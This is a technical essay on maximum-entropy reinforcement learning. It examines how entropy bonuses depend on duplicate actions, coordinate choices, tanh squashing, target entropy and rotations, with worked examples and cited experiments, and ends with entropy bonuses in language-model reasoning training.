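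Calculating transition entropy directly would require a model that predicts the next state. Baram and colleagues instead train a model that uses the states before and after a step to estimate the probability that each action caused the change. The bonus is the logarithm of the ratio of this probability to the policy's own probability for the action.

Suppose the agent currently chooses evenly among the six labels. After a "go" step, the backward model assigns probability 1/5 to each of the five "go" labels, so the ratio is (1/5)/(1/6) and the bonus is 0.18 nats. After a "stop" step, it assigns probability 1 to the "stop" label, so the ratio is 6 and the bonus is 1.79 nats. The difference pushes the agent towards stopping until the two effects are equally likely.

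In the main experiment, an agent started at the bottom right and had 100 steps to cross four rooms to a goal in the top left corner. Its action list contained up to 35 copies of "right", and a uniform policy over the longest list moves right 92% of the time and left less than 3%. As the number of copies grew, soft actor-critic stopped reaching the goal and stayed near its starting point, whereas the agent with the new bonus still reached it.

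They also trained agents on Atari games, mostly with every sequence of two actions as a separate action, which raised the number of actions from 4 to 16 or from 6 to 36. In several games, a standard Q-learning agent did no better with the longer list, while a version that accounted for redundancy did as well or clearly better. That version has no entropy bonus. When it takes an action, it also records the same outcome for every action that the backward model classifies as equivalent. Its gains therefore show that redundant actions slow learning, but not whether they change the optimum. Similarly, *No Prior Mask* reports that ordinary Q-learning slowed down or collapsed in the four rooms as the number of copies rose to 32. In simulated robot control, accounting for redundancy helped considerably when rewards were sparse and made little difference when they were frequent.

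### The bias in transition entropy

When outcomes are random, transition entropy has two parts. The first is the randomness that remains once the agent has chosen its action. The second is how much an action's outcomes differ from the policy's usual outcomes. Including the first part rewards the agent for choosing actions with random outcomes. In the earlier choice between reading a bit and triggering a random event, it makes the agent trigger the event two-thirds of the time.

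Baram and colleagues leave out the first part because it is undesirable for control. Without it, the agent picks each option half the time in the same choice. The part they keep, averaged over the policy's actions, is the mutual information between the action and the next state, which measures how much knowing the action helps to predict that state. The agent therefore earns a bonus for having influence over the next state, as it would under empowerment.

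In the maintenance problem, doing nothing and making the largest repair, level 9, can lead to the same 18 conditions when the machine is away from the ends of the scale. The more likely a condition is after one of these actions, the less likely it is after the other. Choosing each action half the time makes all 18 conditions equally likely, and no other policy does. With no task reward, the controller therefore never makes a moderate repair, and it chooses both doing nothing and the largest repair five times as often as it would under a uniform reference.

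Transition entropy also depends on how the designer describes states. If each of the five "go" labels lit a different lamp and the state description included the lamps, the labels would lead to five different states and the agent would again go with probability 5/6. Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Off-Policy Maximum Entropy RL with Future State and Action Visitation Measures*, use a bonus that depends on the states and actions the agent visits over future steps, or on features of them that the designer chooses. The designer could therefore leave out both the lamps and the action labels. In a later version, *Maximum-Entropy Exploration with Future State-Action Visitation Measures*, they call the best exploration objective an open question.

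### Merging actions before solving

Merging equivalent labels before training removes the duplicates and keeps the ordinary objective. This is simple when the copies are exact, but values and probabilities must be combined differently. *WebOperator* (2025), a system that searches for good actions on websites, adds together the predicted rewards of equivalent actions. In its example, two equivalent actions with scores of 0.4 are merged into one with a score of 0.8, which then ranks above a different action with a score of 0.5. Adding is correct if the scores are probabilities, but if they are payoffs, the merged action is still worth only 0.4, and adding them favors actions that have duplicates.

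Zhong and colleagues extend merging to nearly equivalent actions. They estimate the KL divergence between the next-state distributions of each pair of actions, group actions whose divergence is below a threshold ε, and keep one arbitrary action from each group. In the four-rooms environment with 32 copies of the "right" action, their method still learned quickly, while the performance of Baram and colleagues' method dropped.

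They also prove an upper bound on how much value this merging can lose, but the bound is too loose to justify their thresholds. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.05, it allows a loss of about 3,100, although the agent's total discounted reward can never exceed 100. Their support for thresholds between 0.05 and 0.5 comes from experiments.

A threshold in that range could remove the option of doing nothing. In the maintenance problem, away from the ends of the scale, the divergence between doing nothing and a level 1 repair is 0.20, and between doing nothing and a level 2 repair, 0.39. With ε = 0.5, all three actions can fall into one group, and if the method keeps one of the repairs, the controller can no longer choose to do nothing. To keep that option, a designer has to exempt it from merging. The comparison also ignores differences in cost between actions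 that lead to similar states.

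## How to test whether the coordinates of a continuous action change the policy

With discrete actions, the meaning of "uniform" depends on how many labels the designer gives each effect. With a continuous action, it depends on the coordinate. A designer can describe the same motor command by its throttle setting or by the force it produces, and equal intervals of throttle usually produce unequal intervals of force. The test for this is similar to copying an action:

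1. Express the action in a different coordinate, and adjust the environment so that every physical command keeps its reward and its effect.
2. Solve for the optimal policy at the same temperature, or with the same target entropy if the algorithm tunes the temperature.
3. Convert both policies to the same physical quantity and compare them.

An agent that maximises only reward passes, because the best force is the same whatever number represents it.

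### Entropy and KL divergence under a change of coordinate

Suppose a smooth, invertible function f turns the coordinate u into a = f(u). A small interval around u must hold the same probability as the matching interval around a. If f stretches the interval by a factor |f′(u)|, the density has to fall by that factor:

p(a) = p(u) / |f′(u)|.

With several action dimensions, the stretching factor is |det J|, the absolute determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives of f. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides and averaging over the policy gives the rule for entropy:

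H(a) = H(u) + E[log |det J(u)|].

KL divergence has no such correction, because it averages the logarithm of π/π0, and a change of coordinate divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. It is therefore the same in every coordinate, provided the designer converts the reference along with the policy. The dependence on coordinates comes from choosing the coordinate in which the "uniform" reference has constant density.

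Suppose an engine's throttle u runs from 0 to 1 and produces a force F = u². The force is below 0.25 whenever the throttle is below 0.5, which happens half the time if the throttle is uniform, but a quarter of the time if the force is uniform. In force coordinates, the uniform-throttle reference has density 1/(2√F), which is ten times as high near F = 0.01 as near F = 1. An agent with a uniform-force reference would need an extra reward of α ln 10 ≈ 2.30α for the weaker force to prefer it as strongly.

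The entropy rule gives the same result. A uniform throttle policy has zero entropy in throttle coordinates. The average of log 2u is −0.307, so the same policy has an entropy of −0.307 nats in force coordinates, where the maximum is zero. Its KL divergence is therefore 0.307 nats from uniform force and zero from uniform throttle.

The table adds a task reward equal to the force and gives the probability that the optimal policy chooses a force below 0.25.

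| Temperature α | Uniform throttle | Uniform force |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0013 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.165 |
| growing without limit | 0.500 | 0.250 |

At a low temperature, both agents push hard almost all the time, so the choice of coordinate makes little practical difference. At α = 1, a weak push is more than twice as likely with one coordinate as with the other.

E. T. Jaynes met this problem in the 1960s when extending entropy from discrete to continuous quantities. He started with a finite set of points and made them ever denser. Apart from a term that grows with the number of points, the entropy approaches −∫ p log(p/m), where m is the density of the points. Jaynes called m the invariant measure. His expression is minus the KL divergence from m, so m corresponds to the reference policy here. An engineer who divides the throttle into 100 equal settings chooses an m that puts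 half the points below a force of 0.25.

### Changes of unit

A change of units stretches every interval by the same factor, so log |det J| is constant. Some other conversions, such as squaring the throttle, stretch different intervals by different factors.

Mohammadpour and colleagues argue that changing a robot's acceleration unit from metres per second squared to feet per minute squared should not change its optimal policy. One metre per second squared is about 11,811 feet per minute squared, so the change adds log 11,811, or 9.38 nats, to the entropy of each action dimension at every step. At a fixed temperature, this does not change the optimal policy if the agent cannot affect how long the episode lasts, because every policy gains the same total entropy.

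If the agent can end the episode early, the constant that rescaling adds to the entropy changes the agent's incentives. An action between −1 and 1 has a maximum entropy of log 2, or 0.693 nats, so a sufficiently random agent earns a bonus for every extra step. If the designer rescales the action to a range of length 0.5, the maximum becomes log 0.5, or −0.693 nats. The entropy term then penalizes every step, which gives the agent an incentive to end the episode sooner.

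In Yu, Zhang and Xu's five-position chain, a uniform policy over a range of length 2 gains 0.09 on each step that it doesn't finish. The same physical behaviour loses 0.19 per step when the range has length 0.5. When the range has length 1, the maximum entropy is zero, so there is no extra constant and the entropy bonus is the negative of the KL penalty against the uniform distribution.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* that rescaling a bounded action leaves every gradient of the entropy unchanged. This is compatible with the result of Mohammadpour and colleagues because the two concern different algorithms. He and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update, and they add the entropy of the current decision to the training loss but leave future entropy out of the returns. Rescaling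 adds a constant to the entropy, and a constant in that loss has no gradient, so it can't affect the policy, even though their simulated walker can end an episode early by falling. In soft reinforcement learning the constant enters the soft value, so it can change the policy when episode length varies. It also matters in fixed-length episodes if the algorithm adjusts the temperature to reach a target entropy.

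### Target entropy and the range of the action

*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* sets a target for the policy's entropy averaged over states. The policy can therefore be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random where the best action is uncertain.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the temperature's loss function as the average of −α(log π + target), which equals α times the difference between the entropy and the target. Minimising this loss raises α when the entropy is below the target and lowers α when it is above. The usual target is minus the number of action dimensions, so a robot with six motors has a target of −6 nats.

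This convention is still in use. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) lowers the target during training from −1 to −1.9 nats per dimension. For discrete actions, its target is proportional to log |A|, so it grows with the number of actions. The continuous target has no corresponding term for the width of the action range.

Without that term, the same entropy target requires different amounts of randomness in different units. A uniform distribution over an interval of width 0.368 has an entropy of −1 nat. That interval covers 18% of a range from −1 to 1, but 74% of a range from −0.25 to 0.25. No policy can reach −1 nat on a range narrower than 0.368.

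Mohammadpour and colleagues give the example of an action between −0.005 and 0.005. Its maximum entropy is log 0.01, or −4.6 nats. They give the maximum as −2, which is the base-10 logarithm. Because the policy can't reach the target entropy, the algorithm raises the temperature without limit. The policy then approaches the uniform reference, however much reward that loses.

They propose a target that takes the range into account:

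target = w H(U) + (1 − w) H(V).

U is the uniform policy over the whole range, V is the least random policy that a designer would want to allow, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The formula needs V because the entropy of a continuous policy has no lower limit. The paper takes V to be uniform over an interval of width 0.001, which it treats as deterministic for practical purposes, and recommends a w of about 0.77. On a range from −1 to 1, this gives a target of −1.05 nats per dimension, close to the usual target.

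The table shows how much randomness each target requires for a single action dimension. The last two columns give the width of a uniform policy that just meets the target, as a share of the full range.

| Range | Maximum entropy (nats) | Width at the usual target | Width at the proposed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.005 | −4.61 | unreachable | 59% |
| ±0.1 | −1.61 | unreachable | 30% |
| ±0.25 | −0.69 | 74% | 24% |
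| ±1 | 0.69 | 18% | 17% |
| ±4 | 2.08 | 5% | 13% |

The proposed target is reachable on every range wider than 0.001, and its meaning changes much less between units. Some dependence on units remains because V is 0.001 wide in every unit. Making V a fixed fraction of the range would remove this dependence, as would replacing the entropy target with a limit on the average KL divergence from the uniform distribution. A limit of 1.69 nats per dimension matches the usual target on a range from −1 to 1 and requires the same physical behaviour in any other unit.

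Mohammadpour and colleagues tested their methods on the DeepMind Control suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, and expressed the actions on several scales. At a fixed temperature of 0.25, they divided the entropy by its range, as they do for discrete actions. This didn't lower test rewards, and it raised them in many tasks.

With automatic temperatures, they tested scales of ±0.1, ±0.25, ±1 and ±4. Where the usual target was unreachable, which by the arithmetic above happens only at ±0.1, the temperature became very high and learning failed. On another scale, the usual and proposed targets both led to extremely low temperatures and similar performance. The proposed target therefore prevents a serious failure, but it isn't better on every scale. Results still varied with the scale under their method. They note that their optimiser and loss functions are not scale-invariant, so part of the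 dependence on units comes from outside the entropy term.

### Latent and executed actions

Most policies for continuous control sample a latent action u from an unbounded Gaussian distribution, but motors have limits. The program therefore converts u into an executed action a within those limits. It can clip u at the limits or pass it through a smooth function such as tanh, which maps every real number to a value between −1 and 1.

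The tanh function hardly changes distances near zero, but it squeezes every latent action above 3 into the interval between 0.995 and 1. A policy can therefore be very random in latent coordinates yet predictable in the commands that reach the motor. The table shows three Gaussian policies. A command is near a limit if it lies in the outer 5% of the range at either end. A uniform policy over the commands would have an entropy of 0.69 nats, and 10% of its commands would be near a limit.

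| Latent mean | Latent standard deviation | Latent entropy | Executed entropy | Near a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.42 | 0.67 | 14% |
| 0 | 3 | 2.52 | −1.10 | 62% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.42 | −1.37 | 70% |

Tripling the standard deviation raises the latent entropy by 1.10 nats and lowers the executed entropy by 1.77 nats. Moving the mean to 2 leaves the latent entropy unchanged, although most commands are close to the upper limit.

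With the task reward set to zero, a bonus for executed entropy makes the agent choose uniformly among the commands. But a bonus for latent entropy has no optimum, because the agent can always widen its Gaussian. As the Gaussian widens, the executed action approaches a random choice between the two limits, with equal probability. A motor would then switch at random between full power in one direction and full power in the other.

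An engineer who works in latent coordinates can still use a uniform reference over commands by converting it to the density ½(1 − tanh² u), which is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 0.91.

Soft actor-critic measures the executed entropy because its formula for the policy's probability includes the tanh correction. He and colleagues report that PPO programs commonly measure the latent entropy instead. They mention one exception, the training code of the physics simulator Brax.

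### Experiments with muscles and a simulated dog

He and colleagues used PPO with clipped Gaussian actions to train a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles to walk. The policy walked well, but 89% of its muscle commands were within 5% of fully off or fully on. Muscles respond to commands with a delay and activate faster than they relax, which could have caused this. But when the researchers removed the delay, or made activation and relaxation equally fast, the proportion barely changed.

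To find out why so many commands were near a limit, they recalculated the proportion for the same states with part of the policy altered. It was 84% when they removed the noise and kept the mean action, and 78% when they centred the mean and kept the noise. The mean or the noise alone was therefore enough to produce most of the effect. In 82% of cases, the mean lay outside the range the muscles could execute.

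The gradients of the entropy suggest why. Latent entropy has zero gradient with respect to the mean, and its gradient with respect to the logarithm of the standard deviation σ is 1 however wide the policy is. Executed entropy adds the average of log(1 − tanh² u), whose gradient with respect to the mean is −2E[tanh u]. This has the opposite sign to the mean, so the bonus pulls the mean towards the centre. The gradient with respect to log σ becomes 1 − 2σ²E[1 − tanh² u]. For a centred policy, this is negative once σ exceeds about 0.9, so the bonus then narrows the policy.

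They replaced clipping with tanh and trained three versions of the walker that differed only in the entropy term. Each version trained for 145 million steps with three random seeds. The table gives averages over the seeds.

| Measure | Latent entropy | No entropy bonus | Executed entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands near a limit | 71.42% | 29.76% | 18.83% |
| Near a limit, noise removed | 60.72% | 25.67% | 11.62% |
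| Near a limit, mean centred | 51.80% | 1.53% | 2.43% |
| Return | 13,829 | 16,011 | 15,539 |

The latent bonus more than doubled the proportion of extreme commands compared with no bonus. The executed bonus reduced that proportion, mainly by keeping the mean away from the limits. The version without a bonus had slightly less noise than the version with the executed bonus, but its means were much more extreme.

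He and colleagues repeated the experiment on a simulated dog that has to stand up, with 38 action dimensions and a separately written PPO program. Commands were again near a limit most often with the latent bonus (45.57% of the time), less often with no bonus (23.64%) and least often with the executed bonus (5.26%). The order stayed the same when they evaluated every policy on the same states and when they varied the definition of "near" from 1% to 10% of the range. Each joint command jumped directly from one extreme to the other about 4.7 times per second with the latent bonus and about once every 18 seconds with the executed bonus.

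Further training runs on the dog limit what can be concluded about entropy from these results. In these runs, He and colleagues replaced the entropy bonus with a direct penalty on the mean for departing from zero. Penalising the square of the latent mean left 1.60% of mean actions near a limit, compared with 1.91% for the executed-entropy bonus. Penalising the square of tanh of the mean left only 0.09%. A designer who only wants moderate commands therefore doesn't need an entropy bonus. However, the policy with the latent-mean penalty had a standard deviation a little over half that of the executed-entropy policy, and its return was 129 points lower.

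The returns don't show which bonus is better in general, because the walker's return was highest with no bonus and the dog's was highest with the executed one. Extreme commands aren't always a fault, since earlier research found that policies using only the action limits can solve many control tasks. The experiments used one entropy weight, one algorithm and three seeds per condition, all in simulation. They establish that the coordinate in which the program measures entropy can greatly change the motor commands, and that this change may not be visible in the return.

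### Diffusion and flow policies

Newer policies generate actions in several steps from random noise, which lets them represent several distinct good actions at once. They usually end with tanh, so their designers also have to choose whether to measure entropy before or after it.

*Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Sanokowski, Patil and Khadiv, 2026) compares executed entropy with latent entropy for a diffusion policy, which turns noise into an action by gradually removing the noise. The comparison used five control tasks, with three target entropies for each choice and four seeds per setting. Return was substantially less robust with executed entropy, particularly in a swimming task and in a task that rarely gives any reward.

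This is the best evidence here in favour of latent entropy, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The choice of coordinate changed the policy's training objective, value estimates and automatic temperature at the same time. The two versions also used different target entropies, because the same number means different things in the two coordinates. The comparison reports returns but not how often the policies used extreme commands.

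Sanokowski and colleagues also tried a diffusion process that stays within the limits at every step and so needs no tanh. Its average return was 564 at its best target, compared with 585 for latent entropy at the corresponding setting. At least on these tasks, a designer can therefore avoid the distortion from tanh while losing little return.

*Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent and Entropy Constraints* (Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that the entropy of the action matters, rather than that of the latent variable. Its policy carries noise to an action along a smooth path, and the paper derives a correction to the policy's entropy for the distortion from tanh. The action's entropy is the right quantity for identifying the reference policy, because only the entropy of the executed action corresponds to a uniform reference over commands. The evidence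 on whether using it also improves learning is mixed.

### Rotations

Some actions have no flat coordinates that cover them evenly. For a robot hand that can turn to any orientation in three dimensions, the set of rotations is curved, like the surface of a globe. If we choose latitude and longitude uniformly on a globe, half the points fall more than 45 degrees from the equator, although those regions cover only 29% of the surface. Rotations cluster in a similar way if we describe them by three successive angles and choose each angle uniformly.

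Rotations have a natural uniform distribution, the one that stays the same however we turn the coordinate axes. Symmetry therefore determines Jaynes's m for rotations, though not for the throttle. However, the usual entropy bonus doesn't measure departure from this distribution.

*A Primer on SO(3) Action Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schuck, Samy and Schoellig, 2025) shows this with quaternions, which describe a rotation by four numbers whose squares add up to 1. A policy samples four numbers from a Gaussian, and the environment rescales them to unit length. If the Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, the resulting rotations are exactly uniform. The entropy bonus is computed from the distribution of the four numbers before rescaling, and comes to 5.68 nats.

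Now suppose the policy raises the mean of the first number, which determines how close the rotation is to no rotation. The rotations concentrate, but the agent still receives the full bonus of 5.68 nats because the entropy of a Gaussian doesn't depend on its mean. At a mean of 10, the agent's behavior is almost predictable, with a typical rotation of about 18 degrees, compared with an average of 126 degrees under the uniform distribution.

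The change-of-variables rule can't correct this directly, because rescaling is not invertible. Multiplying all four numbers by 2 gives the same rotation, so the policy can vary their overall size without affecting the robot. This is a continuous version of duplicate action labels. Soft actor-critic corrects for tanh but not for the rescaling, which the environment applies later. Schuck and colleagues note that no closed-form correction for the rescaling is readily available.

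They trained agents to reach a target orientation within 50 steps, with 50 runs for each setting. They compared soft actor-critic with TD3, which has no entropy bonus and explores by adding noise to a deterministic policy. When the reward at each step was minus the remaining angle to the target, the two performed about equally well with quaternions. When the reward was −1 for every step away from the target, soft actor-critic averaged −30.2 with quaternions and TD3 averaged −9.2.

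Schuck and colleagues attribute this gap to the entropy bonus. The algorithms differ in other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't prove it. They therefore also varied the strength of the entropy term. A stronger term made the numbers in the action larger without making the rotations more varied, which supports their explanation.

The recommended action is a small turn from the current orientation, described by three numbers that give its axis and angle. These coordinates are almost flat over small angles. The designer should also limit the numbers to the largest turn the robot can make in one step. Without that limit, the agent can increase the numbers beyond the largest turn, which makes the direction of the turn less sensitive to noise while the entropy bonus stays the same. With the limit, soft actor-critic averaged −7.9 on the task with the −1 reward, close to TD3's −6.9.

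## How to estimate the cost of forced randomness

Even after a designer chooses how to count and measure actions, a uniform reference keeps some probability on every action, including bad ones. Before training, the designer can estimate how much probability the bad actions keep from the temperature, the number of actions and the difference in value between good and bad actions.

### The value gap

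Suppose a state offers N actions, of which k are acceptable. The acceptable actions all have the same value, and each of the others is worth Δ less. The optimal policy weights every action by exp(Q/α), so an acceptable action is exp(Δ/α) times as likely as an unacceptable one. Adding up the two groups gives

P(unacceptable) = (N − k) / [ (N − k) + k exp(Δ/α) ].

To keep this probability at or below ε, the gap has to satisfy

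Δ ≥ α ln[ ((N − k)/k) × ((1 − ε)/ε) ].

The table shows the gap for one acceptable action and ε = 0.001.

| Number of actions | Gap required | Part due to the number of actions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1α | 2.2α |
| 1,000 | 13.8α | 6.9α |
| 100,000 | 18.4α | 11.5α |

The last row is about the size of a language model's vocabulary. In every row, the agent would need the remaining 6.9α even if the reference split its probability evenly between acceptable and unacceptable actions.

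Action values rarely fall into just two groups, but if Δ is the gap between the worst acceptable action and the best unacceptable one, the formula still gives an upper limit on the probability of error. In the last period of the maintenance problem, only doing nothing is acceptable, and the cheapest repair costs 0.1. For ε = 0.001, the formula gives a maximum temperature of 0.011. The exact maximum is 0.0145, because the formula treats every repair as costing 0.1 and the larger ones cost more.

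For continuous actions, the acceptable share of the range replaces k/N. If a drone must keep each of its four rotors within a tenth of that rotor's range, the acceptable share is one in 10,000 and the required gap is 16.1α.

An error rate of 0.001 per step gives a 63% chance of at least one unacceptable action over 1,000 independent steps. Reducing that chance to 1% requires an error rate ε of about 0.00001, which raises the gap for ten actions from 9.1α to 13.7α.

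The average loss is less alarming, because it can't exceed α ln N in one decision. An agent can always take the best action with certainty, so a random policy is optimal only if its entropy bonus, which is at most α ln N, makes up for the reward it gives up. With ten actions in two groups, the largest average loss is 1.1α, at a gap of 2.1α, where the agent errs about half the time. Errors become rarer as the loss from each one grows, provided that Q measures that loss correctly.

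### How later entropy can reverse the gap

Q includes expected future entropy bonuses, so Δ can differ from the gap in reward. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that the difference can be large enough to make the wrong action look better.

In their smallest example, the agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and a positive number to a bad one. In the good state, the agent picks again and earns 1 if the number is between −0.1 and 0.1, and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The temperature is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99.

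An agent that maximises reward goes to the good state and hits the target every time. The target covers a tenth of the range, so hitting it reliably requires a KL divergence from uniform of at least ln 10, or 2.30 nats. In the bad state, the agent can act uniformly without penalty. The good state's reward is only 2 higher, so the bad state has the higher soft value.

At the exact optimum, the agent enters the bad state 57% of the time. Soft actor-critic did worse, because the mean of its policy settled in the middle of the positive numbers. PPO, a policy-gradient method, learned to pick negative numbers when run without an entropy bonus. Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty wouldn't help, because both states have the same range of actions and the constant difference between the two objectives cancels.

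Zhang and colleagues also prove a general result for continuous actions. They insert an extra state between a chosen state and each state that can follow it. Some actions in the extra state lead to the original next state, and the others end the episode. By adjusting the widths of these two sets of actions and the final reward, they can give the extra state any soft value. This lets them make the optimal entropy-regularised policy at the chosen state match any distribution, while the policy with the highest reward stays the same. If they do this at every state, the entropy-regularised optimum can match the worst policy in the original problem.

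Longer training wouldn't fix this problem, because it is a property of the optimum. The result doesn't show how often real tasks have such a structure, and the effect depends strongly on the temperature. In the small example, the order of the two states flips at α = 0.87, and at α = 0.2 the exact optimum enters the bad state only about once in 2,000 attempts.

### Control tasks that need precision

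Zhang and colleagues looked for the same effect in practice by comparing soft actor-critic, at a fixed temperature of 0.2, with PPO on six simulated tasks, using five random seeds. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle along a curved track, flying a four-rotor drone along a path and controlling a four-legged robot with eight joints. Soft actor-critic did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall and making a one-legged robot hop.

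In the simplified version of the quadrotor task, two rotors stay off and the agent controls only thrust and pitch. In the realistic version, it sets the speed of each of the four rotors. Soft actor-critic learned the simplified version quickly but failed every time on the realistic one, although PPO learned it. The realistic version has harder dynamics, but the extra controls seem to matter too. Under the formula, two more rotors that must each stay within a tenth of their range raise the required gap by about 4.6α.

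To test whether entropy was responsible, they trained a second set of value estimates on the same data without entropy. At a moment when the vehicle was about to leave the track, the ordinary estimates were higher for steering further away, towards states where the policy was more random. The estimates without entropy were higher for steering back and braking, which is what PPO had learned to do.

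They then modified soft actor-critic to use the estimates without entropy in states where the two sets differed greatly. The table gives the average return (higher is better) and standard deviation.

| Version of soft actor-critic | Vehicle | Realistic quadrotor | Hopping robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed temperature, 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| Automatic temperature | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
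| Entropy-free estimates where the two differ | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The last row is stronger evidence that entropy hurts performance than the comparison with PPO, which differs from soft actor-critic in many other ways. The quadrotor result is fairly clear, but the vehicle runs vary so much that the size of the improvement is uncertain. Automatic tuning applies one temperature to all states, so it can't reduce randomness only where precision matters. It improved results on the vehicle, worsened them on the quadrotor and didn't surpass PPO on either.

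The same distortion helped on the tasks where soft actor-critic did better. The hopping robot learned to lean forward, which had a low value under the entropy-free estimates at that stage of training but later led to higher rewards. PPO's policy narrowed too early, and its agent stayed stuck in front of the wall.

### What the randomness provides

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, supplied the theory of robustness that Levine had found missing in 2018. They proved that the entropy-regularised objective equals the worst-case return over a set of reward functions not much lower than the original. The worst-case reward function lowers the reward most for the actions the policy uses most, so spreading probability over several actions limits the loss.

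Eysenbach and Levine proved a lower bound on worst-case performance when the environment's behavior changes. The bound requires training on a more pessimistic reward, based on the logarithm of the intended one. It covers an amount of disturbance at least equal to the policy's total entropy over the episode, so a higher temperature gives more protection. They stress that robustness appears only at relatively large temperatures.

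This puts robustness in conflict with precision. If only one of ten actions is acceptable and a policy takes it 99.9% of the time, the policy's entropy is at most 0.010 nats per step, compared with 2.303 for a uniform policy. The policy therefore gets almost no protection from its own randomness.

The kind of disturbance also matters. Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The maximum-entropy policy used many routes and often got around the obstacle, while the deterministic policy almost always hit it. However, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues found in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that action entropy typically spreads randomness around a single main route, which handles small disturbances but can fail badly when something blocks the route. In a similar test, rewarding the agent for visiting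 a wide range of states often got it past the obstacle.

Ashlag and colleagues also prove that no entropy bonus can exactly reproduce worst-case performance under changed dynamics, and that entropy can make performance in the worst outcomes arbitrarily poor. In their experiments, however, adding action entropy often helped. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports mixed results, for noisy observations. In two simulated physical systems, robustness improved as the entropy weight rose to an intermediate level. Above that level, robustness kept improving in one system but got worse in the other.

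The second argument for entropy is that it makes learning easier. Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2019), using a five-by-five grid with a small reward in one corner and a larger one in another. They calculated every gradient exactly, so sampling noise couldn't affect the outcome. About 25% of random starting points still led to the smaller reward. Adding an entropy bonus and reducing it during training brought that share to zero.

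This happened because the ordinary objective is almost flat around the inferior solution, and worse policies lie between that solution and the better one. With the bonus, many small changes to the inferior policy improve the objective.

Ahmed and colleagues then varied the noise of Gaussian policies directly in three simulated robots. For a hopping robot and a walking robot, noisier training allowed larger learning steps, and the final reward was two to eight times as high as with little noise. For a running robot, the final reward barely improved. Ahmed and colleagues switched the noise off before scoring the policies, so an agent can keep this benefit without acting randomly after training.

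### Removing the pull or weakening it

The pull towards uniform acts on the agent's current choice and also on its estimates of future value. The common remedies affect these differently.

| Remedy | Randomness of the current action | Entropy in future values |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the fixed temperature | Smaller | Smaller |
| Tune the temperature to an entropy target | Near the target on average | Still present |
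| Anneal the temperature to zero | None by the end | None by the end |
| Act on the mean at deployment | None | Still present |
| Leave entropy out of future values | Still present | None |

Annealing, which means lowering the temperature gradually during training, is the only remedy here that removes both. It also fits the grid experiment, where the bonus helped early on but was unnecessary later. The temperature has to reach zero, however. If it stops at 0.01, an agent with ten actions and one acceptable choice still needs a value gap of 0.09 to keep errors below one in a thousand. Annealing also removes any robustness that came from acting randomly.

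Acting on the mean stops the agent from sampling a bad action by chance, which makes the 63% calculation irrelevant. It can't repair a policy whose mean is in the wrong place, as it was for soft actor-critic in the small example. A mean can also fall between two good solutions. If a policy passes an obstacle on the left or the right with equal probability, its average action leads straight into the obstacle. (Taking the most likely action avoids this second problem.)

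Yu and colleagues recommended leaving entropy out of future values to stop agents from prolonging episodes. The modified soft actor-critic of Zhang and colleagues does this only in states where the two sets of estimates disagree. Leaving entropy out removes the agent's incentive to seek states where precision doesn't matter, but the value-gap formula still applies to each choice.

### Entropy bonuses in language-model reasoning

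The formula can be tested on very large action sets using language models. In reasoning training, a model writes a solution of up to several thousand tokens, and a program typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The model's entropy tends to fall sharply during this training, leaving it with only a few ways to approach a problem. The standard remedy is an entropy bonus.

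Only a few tokens are plausible at any given point in a text. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* reports that, on average, fewer than five of Qwen2.5-7B's 152,064 tokens have a probability above one in a million. If five tokens are acceptable, keeping the combined probability of the rest below 0.001 requires a gap of 17.2α.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, tested how the bonus's effect depends on answer length. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. With limits of 512 tokens for mathematics and 32 for Countdown, bonus weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy. With limits of 4,096 tokens or more, every weight they tried lowered accuracy in mathematics. A weight of 0.01 lowered Countdown accuracy by 30 percentage points at 32 tokens and by 64.1 points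 at 512 tokens, where the model scored 64.12% without a bonus.

They explain this with the same arithmetic as the 1,000-step example. If the bonus moves a probability ε to invalid tokens at each step, a solution of T tokens stays coherent with probability (1 − ε)^T. This formula assumes that any invalid token makes the solution incoherent, although a model may recover from some of them. It also can't directly explain the test scores, because during testing the model sampled only from its most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 70%, which excludes most of the invalid ones. At least part of the damage must therefore have come from the model's training on its own incoherent solutions.

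The value-gap formula roughly shows why the weight matters so much. If we treat the weight as α and assume one acceptable token among 150,000, the required gap is 0.019 at a weight of 0.001 and 0.19 at a weight of 0.01. At the higher weight, a wrong token becomes rare only if it lowers the chance of a correct answer by at least 19 percentage points. That chance also depends on later tokens. As they become more random, the answer is more likely to fail whatever the model writes now, so the actual gap between acceptable and wrong tokens shrinks and the current token becomes more random too.

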